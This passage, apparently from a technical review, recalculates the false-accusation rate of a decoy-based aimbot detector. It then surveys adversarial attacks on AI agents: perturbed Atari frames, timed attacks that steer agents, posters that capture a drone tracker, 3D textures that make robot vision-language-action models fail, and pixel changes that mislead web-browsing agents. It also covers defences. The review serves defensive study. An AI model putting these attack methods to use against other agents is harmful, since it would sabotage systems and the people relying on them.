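A developer who bans players on this evidence needs to know the false-accusation rate, which is the chance that an honest player reaches the threshold in a match. AimTrap reports rates that are far too low because it misapplies its own formula.

Let p be the chance that the network misjudges one honest interaction, and n the number of interactions in a match. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least T errors is

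P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = T to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k interactions from n. Wang and colleagues give this formula, but the rates in their results are simply p to the power T. With p = 2.64% and T = 3, that is 0.0264³, or 0.00184%. The two agree only when n equals T, so the calculation assumes that the player meets just three decoys and that the network gets all three wrong. In the honest matches, players averaged 15 interactions. There are 455 ways to choose three from 15, and the formula then gives 0.66%, about 360 times the reported rate.

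The error rate was lower in the live matches, at 1 in 306. Wang and colleagues report a false-accusation rate of 0.0000035% for these matches and attribute it to a threshold of 1, but that figure is (1/306)³, which corresponds to a threshold of 3. With a threshold of 1, the system would have accused one of the 20 honest players. With a threshold of 3 and 15 interactions, the formula gives a rate of 0.0015%.

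Such small percentages are easier to judge as numbers of people. Wang and colleagues put Counter-Strike 2's average online population at about 900,000. If that many honest players each finished one match, the expected number of false accusations would be:

| Threshold T | p to the power T, p = 2.64% | Full formula, p = 2.64% | Full formula, p = 1 in 306 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 | 298,000 | 43,000 |
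| 2 | 630 | 52,000 | 980 |
| 3 | 17 | 5,900 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 470 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 28 | 0.001 |

The 17 and the 14 at a threshold of 3 are close only by coincidence, because the 17 comes from the wrong formula and the 14 from a lower error.

Whether 14 false accusations are acceptable depends on how often people play and how many of them cheat. At that rate, an honest player who plays 500 matches a year has about a 0.8% chance of being falsely accused at least once that year. With the higher error, the chance is 96%. If 1% of the 900,000 players use a visual aimbot and the system catches all 9,000, then with the higher error it would also accuse about 5,900 honest players, so 40% of the people flagged would be innocent.

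A threshold of 5 would have cut the expected false accusations from 5,900 to 28, even with the higher error. It would still have caught all 20 cheaters in the live test, because each had at least five interactions that the network attributed to an aimbot. Honest players had between 7 and 29 interactions per match, so the threshold should also rise with the number of interactions. At a threshold of 3 and an error of 2.64%, the risk of a false accusation is 0.06% for the player with 7 interactions and 4% for the player with 29.

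### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that interactions are independent and that the probabilities are the same each time. Wang and colleagues justify this by noting that the decoys are in different places and that players meet them at different times. But the same person is aiming each time, and some players habitually rest their aim where they expect an opponent to appear. If a decoy happens to be there, the network may misjudge such a player repeatedly.

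Even a few such players would greatly increase the number of false accusations. Suppose the network misclassifies 1% of honest players in 20% of their interactions, and everyone else so rarely that the overall error is still 1 in 306. A player in that 1% then has a 60% chance of reaching a threshold of 3 in a match with 15 interactions. Among 900,000 honest players, this would produce about 5,400 false accusations instead of 14.

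Requiring the same result in a second match, as Wang and colleagues suggest, wouldn't solve this. It would only reduce the 5,400 to about 3,300, because the same people would be at risk both times. A test with 20 players could easily miss the problem, since there is an 82% chance that none of them would belong to the unlucky 1%.

The average error is also uncertain because the sample is small. One mistake in 306 interactions is compatible with a true error rate as high as 1.54%, at the 95% confidence level. Even if the interactions were independent, that rate would produce about 1,300 false accusations per 900,000 players instead of 14. Counting whole matches gives even less assurance, since 20 honest matches without an accusation can't rule out a false-accusation rate of 14%.

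To show directly that the rate is no higher than 0.0015%, a tester would need records of about 200,000 honest players, each for one match, with no accusations. A large game produces that much play within an hour. The developer could collect the records by leaving the decoys in place for a while without banning anyone, but would still need to know which players were honest. Matches played on supervised computers at tournaments might be one way to establish this.

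## Patterns shown to agents that act in virtual worlds

Agents such as game-playing programs and simulated robots choose every action themselves, whereas a visual aimbot only aims and a person still decides where to go. An agent receives an image, acts, and then receives the new image that its action produced. A pattern that misleads the agent does harm only through what the agent does next, and each move also changes how much of the pattern appears in the next image.

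### From wrong actions to failed tasks

Suppose a task takes ten correct actions, and a pattern causes a wrong action with probability 0.1 at each step. If a single error ends the task, as when a character walks off a cliff, the agent succeeds 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time.

If errors can be undone and each one sets the agent back by only one step, the agent needs 12.5 actions on average and almost always finishes eventually. It succeeds 66% of the time with a limit of 12 actions and 99% with a limit of 20. The pattern causes errors at the same rate in all these cases.

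Many tasks lie in between. If only one of the ten steps is irreversible and there is no time limit, the agent succeeds about 90% of the time, and errors at the other nine steps only slow it down.

In practice, an agent's errors are not independent, because a wrong turn may bring it closer to the pattern or take the pattern out of view. Recorded footage can't show this effect, so the aimbot test on recorded matches had the same weakness. Testers therefore let the agent act and count the tasks it completes, or add up its reward, the score it learned to maximise in training.

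### Edited pixels in Atari games

Research on such attacks began with networks that play Atari console games. For *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained networks on four games with three learning algorithms. Each network received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and gave a score or probability to each possible action. The attack applied the fast gradient sign method to every frame, treating the network's highest-rated action as the correct label and pushing the network away from it.

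Changes of at most 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the game score by half or more. This limit is about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, so rounding the image to those levels would erase the changes, and no ordinary screen could display them. The attacker therefore has to alter the pixel values after they leave the game and before they enter the network.

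Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change in a few pixels. The network's input has 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 values, so a limit of 0.001 per value allows about 28 of them to change across the full range. In one frame of Pong, the best such change drew a false ball below the real one, and the network missed the real ball. Changes of this kind lowered scores the most. For most combinations of game and algorithm, they also worked nearly as well when the attacker computed them on a network trained with a different algorithm.

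### Attacks at chosen moments

In Pong, most frames hardly matter. While the ball is far from the paddle, the agent can move either way and still have time to return. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action. They measured this preference as

c = highest action probability − lowest action probability

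and altered the frame only if c reached a chosen threshold. For example, if the probabilities for up, stay and down are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, then c is 0.03 and the attacker waits. If they are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, then c is 0.87, and the attacker alters the frame so that the agent picks down, its least preferred action.

Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the frames reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking all of them. The share of frames in which a pattern fools an agent is a poor measure of harm, because a few decisive frames can affect the reward more than all the others.

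Lin and colleagues also tried to lure agents to a chosen game state. They trained a second network to predict future frames from a sequence of actions, sampled 2,000 sequences, and repeatedly refined the best 400 to find one that ended near the target. They then altered the current frame so that the agent took the first action in that sequence, and planned again from the state that followed. For targets less than 40 steps away, the attack worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. The other two have several enemies that move at random, which made the predictions less accurate.

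The targets were states that random actions had already reached, so the attacker knew each one was reachable. Steering an agent into a particular disaster could be harder.

### What an opponent can change

Both of these attacks edit the image on its way from the game to the agent. An opponent in an online game can rarely do that, because it requires access to the other player's computer or connection. Depending on the game, they might instead be able to choose an outfit, spray a picture on a wall or build something from coloured blocks.

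A pattern placed in the world is weaker in some ways, because the engine alters it before the agent sees it, and the attacker can't change it from frame to frame or switch it on at the decisive moment. But it stays in place without further effort, and every agent that passes may see it.

In *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of attack on groups of learning agents. A camouflage attack changes how objects look to all the targeted agents, but changes nothing else about the objects. The other kind directly alters what the agents perceive, which they consider harder to do. They found that camouflage could reduce the group's overall benefit about as much as the direct attack. Whether a texture in a game engine can produce the appearance the attacker wants is a separate problem.

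### A poster that captures a tracker

A brief error can become permanent in a tracker, which follows one target through a video. Wiyatno and Xu (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, attacked a tracker called GOTURN, which searches only the area around the target's last known box, twice as wide and twice as tall as the box itself. If a person's box is 100 pixels wide, the next search is 200 pixels wide. If a pattern shrinks the box to 40 pixels, the next search is only 80 pixels wide and may miss part of the person.

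They computed posters in a robot simulator, with full access to the tracker, and simulated people and humanoid robots walking past. They measured how much the overlap between the tracker's box and the target dropped compared with an ordinary poster. When the drop was about 0.2, the tracker wavered but recovered once the target had passed. Above 0.4, it consistently lost the target. The most effective posters came from a loss function that rewarded smaller boxes. Posters that enlarged the box were weaker, probably because the larger search area still contained the person.

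Wiyatno and Xu then showed the posters on a 50-inch television and filmed people walking past with a drone. While the drone hovered in place, the tracker locked strongly onto the poster in 57 of 80 runs. The posters that caused this consistently contained dark striped areas. The tracker returned to a person who stood in front of the stripes, but lost them again when they stepped aside.

When the drone used the tracker's output to follow the person, the poster captured the tracker in only 6 of 18 runs. The drone's momentum often carried the camera onwards until the tracker found the person again. Wiyatno and Xu attribute the weaker result to motion blur, uneven light and reflections, none of which they had simulated. With 18 runs, the true rate could be from about 13% to 59%, but the hovering test clearly did not predict the results with a moving camera.

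### Textures on objects that a robot handles

Most recent work on patterns and agents concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to put a bowl on a plate, and output a robot's movements. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the surface of an object in the task but not its shape. They ran each task 50 times in LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups. A differentiable renderer drew the object and supplied the gradients, while the simulator drew everything else.

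These are the average shares of failed tasks when the attacker had full access to the model and wanted only to make it fail:

| Model | Original texture | Random noise | Tex3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% |

Random noise on the object did little, so nearly all the damage came from the optimisation.

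The maker of an adversarial texture can give decisive moments more weight in the loss, although the texture can't appear only at those moments. Chen and colleagues ran every frame through an image encoder and gave more weight to frames where the encoder's output was changing quickly or abruptly. In one example, the weight was 0.20 at the start, 0.90 as the robot grasped the object and 0.32 as it carried the object. This weighting modestly raised the failure rate on OpenVLA, from 82.1% when all frames counted equally to 88.1%.

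Tex3D had a larger advantage over flat patches, except from the original viewpoint, where a flat patch made every task fail and Tex3D did not. With the flat patch, the share of tasks that failed fell to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and to 63.4% when the object turned. With Tex3D, it stayed between 80.8% and 88.1% across changes of angle, rotation and position. On a real robot arm with 3D-printed objects, Tex3D made 66.8% to 67.6% of tasks fail. Flat patches made 40.8% to 50.8% fail, or 49.8% to 56.6% if they were designed by averaging over viewing conditions.

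Four common defences hardly helped. The failure rate stayed between 86.6% and 87.3% with JPEG compression, added noise, blurring or fewer colour levels. All four mainly disturb fine detail. Tex3D's textures probably contain little fine detail, because the method sets one colour at each corner of the object's mesh and blends the colours in between. Chen and colleagues suggest training on more varied scenes and ruling out implausible movements, but did not test either.

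### Pushing the arm without spoiling the task

Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *UniTexture* that Tex3D computes a separate texture for each task. They instead computed one texture for ten tasks at once, painted it on either a plate or a bowl, and tried to make the arm drift upwards. Averaged over two models and two groups of tasks, the task success rate was 90.0% with the simulator's own images, 81.1% with random noise on the object and 48.4% with the adversarial texture.

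The results show only a loose connection between wrong movements and failed tasks. On π0.5, with a painted plate, the success rate was 33% with a texture computed to push the arm upwards and 91% with one computed to push it downwards. The robot has to reach down to the table anyway, so a downward push often matches the movement it would have made. The downward texture also moved the arm much less, which accounts for part of the difference. The sideways results are easier to compare because the two textures pushed the arm left and right by nearly the same amount. Success was 68% with one and 45% with the other.

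Conversely, one texture disrupted OpenVLA without controlling it. With the texture painted on a bowl, the model succeeded only 25% of the time, but on average the arm moved slightly downwards, against the attacker's aim. Random noise on the same bowl cut success to 53%.

The two papers report different results on transfer between models. Chen and colleagues report that textures computed on OpenVLA made π0.5 fail in 28% to 37% of trials. In Dai and colleagues' tests, π0.5 failed in only 3% to 8%, little more than it did without an attack. A texture that must work across ten tasks may have less room for features that transfer between models. Textures computed on π0.5 cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 26% and 61%, but this is weaker evidence of shared flaws because OpenVLA is so sensitive to changes in appearance.

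### Failures that would have happened anyway

Some robot models fail so easily that a high failure rate is weak evidence that a pattern is effective. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) reports that a patch on the robot's own arm made a model fail every task. But ordinary Gaussian noise in the image made the same model fail 48% of the time on average, and scattered black and white pixels made it fail 85% of the time.

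In *DMT-Attack*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce natural-looking textures and kept those that disrupted the robot most. As Liang and colleagues did for detectors, they used a conditional success rate, counting only episodes that the robot solved when a plain coloured area took the texture's place in the image. The optimised textures made the robot fail in 57.9% of these episodes, compared with 44.7% for the patch method from *When Robots Obey the Patch* and 19.7% for unoptimised natural textures.

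The attack success rate counts only episodes that change from success to failure, so it needs to be compared with the rate for an unoptimised texture. In one set of 30 episodes, OpenVLA-OFT solved 18 with the plain area and 20 with an unoptimised texture. Six of the original 18 failed with the texture, giving an attack success rate of 33% even though the robot solved more episodes overall.

Xia and colleagues describe the textures as suitable for a tablecloth, but in the tests they always occupied the same upper-left part of the image. The results therefore show that natural-looking pixels can disrupt a robot model, but not how well a real tablecloth would work.

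### An agent that looks again

The drone in Wiyatno and Xu's test often recovered because it happened to be moving. An agent can also move on purpose. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a system called Rein-EAD to gather several views before settling on an answer. One network combines each new image with a memory of the earlier ones and makes a prediction. Another uses that memory to choose the next camera movement. Its reward for a move is roughly

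prediction loss before the move − prediction loss after it

so a move that reduces the loss from 2.0 to 0.5 earns 1.5. The system doesn't need to recognise a patch. It learns to look for views that make the answer clearer.

They tested the system on faces, on scanned 3D objects and on vehicles in the driving simulator CARLA, using attacks that it had not met in training. In CARLA, each patch was on a vehicle's side and covered 25% of the vehicle's box in the first view. These are the average precision figures for finding the vehicles:

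| Attack | No defence | Best of six other defences | Rein-EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Patch averaged over views | 28.5% | 76.1% | 82.8% |
| Patch that also disturbs hidden layers | 28.6% | 75.5% | 82.0% |
| Universal patch | 35.9% | 75.2% | 82.1% |
| Camouflage of Hu, Chu and colleagues | 38.9% | 51.3% | 82.9% |

The attacks hardly affected Rein-EAD. The camouflage result is the most impressive, because the other defences mostly look for noisy patches and missed it.

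Some of the benefit comes from movement alone. In the face tests, random camera movements cut the success rates of three attacks to below 10%, but a fourth, which averaged over 3D viewing angles, still succeeded 76.8% of the time. The full system reduced that to 7.4%, so the choice of views and the memory also matter against this kind of attack.

On the 3D objects, adaptive attacks succeeded 29.0% of the time, compared with at most 4.3% for the other attacks. Against the other defences, adaptive attacks succeeded 45% to 100% of the time. The attacks in the CARLA table aimed to hide the vehicle from the detector and did not target the camera's movements, so those figures are probably too favourable.

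The patches in these tests also covered only part of each object, which left some of the surface unaltered for the agent to see. A texture like Tex3D's covers the whole surface, so the agent would still see it after walking around the object. More views also take time. An agent examining a parked car may have time for several, but one facing an armed opponent may not have time for even one more.

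### Agents that play commercial games

Large image-and-text models now also play games, and *VideoGameBench* (2025) tests whether they can complete popular ones. A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no test of adversarial textures placed inside a game against these models, either in Minecraft or in a commercial game, though such a test may exist.

The closest evidence on agents that read a screen comes from web browsing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which imperceptible changes to less than 5% of a web page's pixels succeeded against visual browsing agents 67% of the time. Letting the agent reflect on its answer or explore several plans made some attacks more successful, because the altered content had more chances to influence its reasoning. A website's owner can make such changes in practice,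 which an opponent in an Atari game cannot do. However, a web page reaches the agent flat and evenly lit, unlike a texture in a 3D game.

The robot experiments are closer in that respect, since the textures sit on objects and the agent acts on what it sees. They suggest that game-playing agents could be vulnerable too, but they don't show how vulnerable. Robot tasks often depend on one precise grasp, whereas a game may give an agent many chances to correct a mistake. An opponent would also seldom know which model the agent uses, and the robot studies report conflicting results on how well textures transfer between models.

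A game's developer could run a direct test fairly easily by starting the agent from the same saved positions with each of three textures (original, random and adversarial) and counting completed tasks. The test would need many runs, because with only 30 for each texture, a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60% could still be chance.
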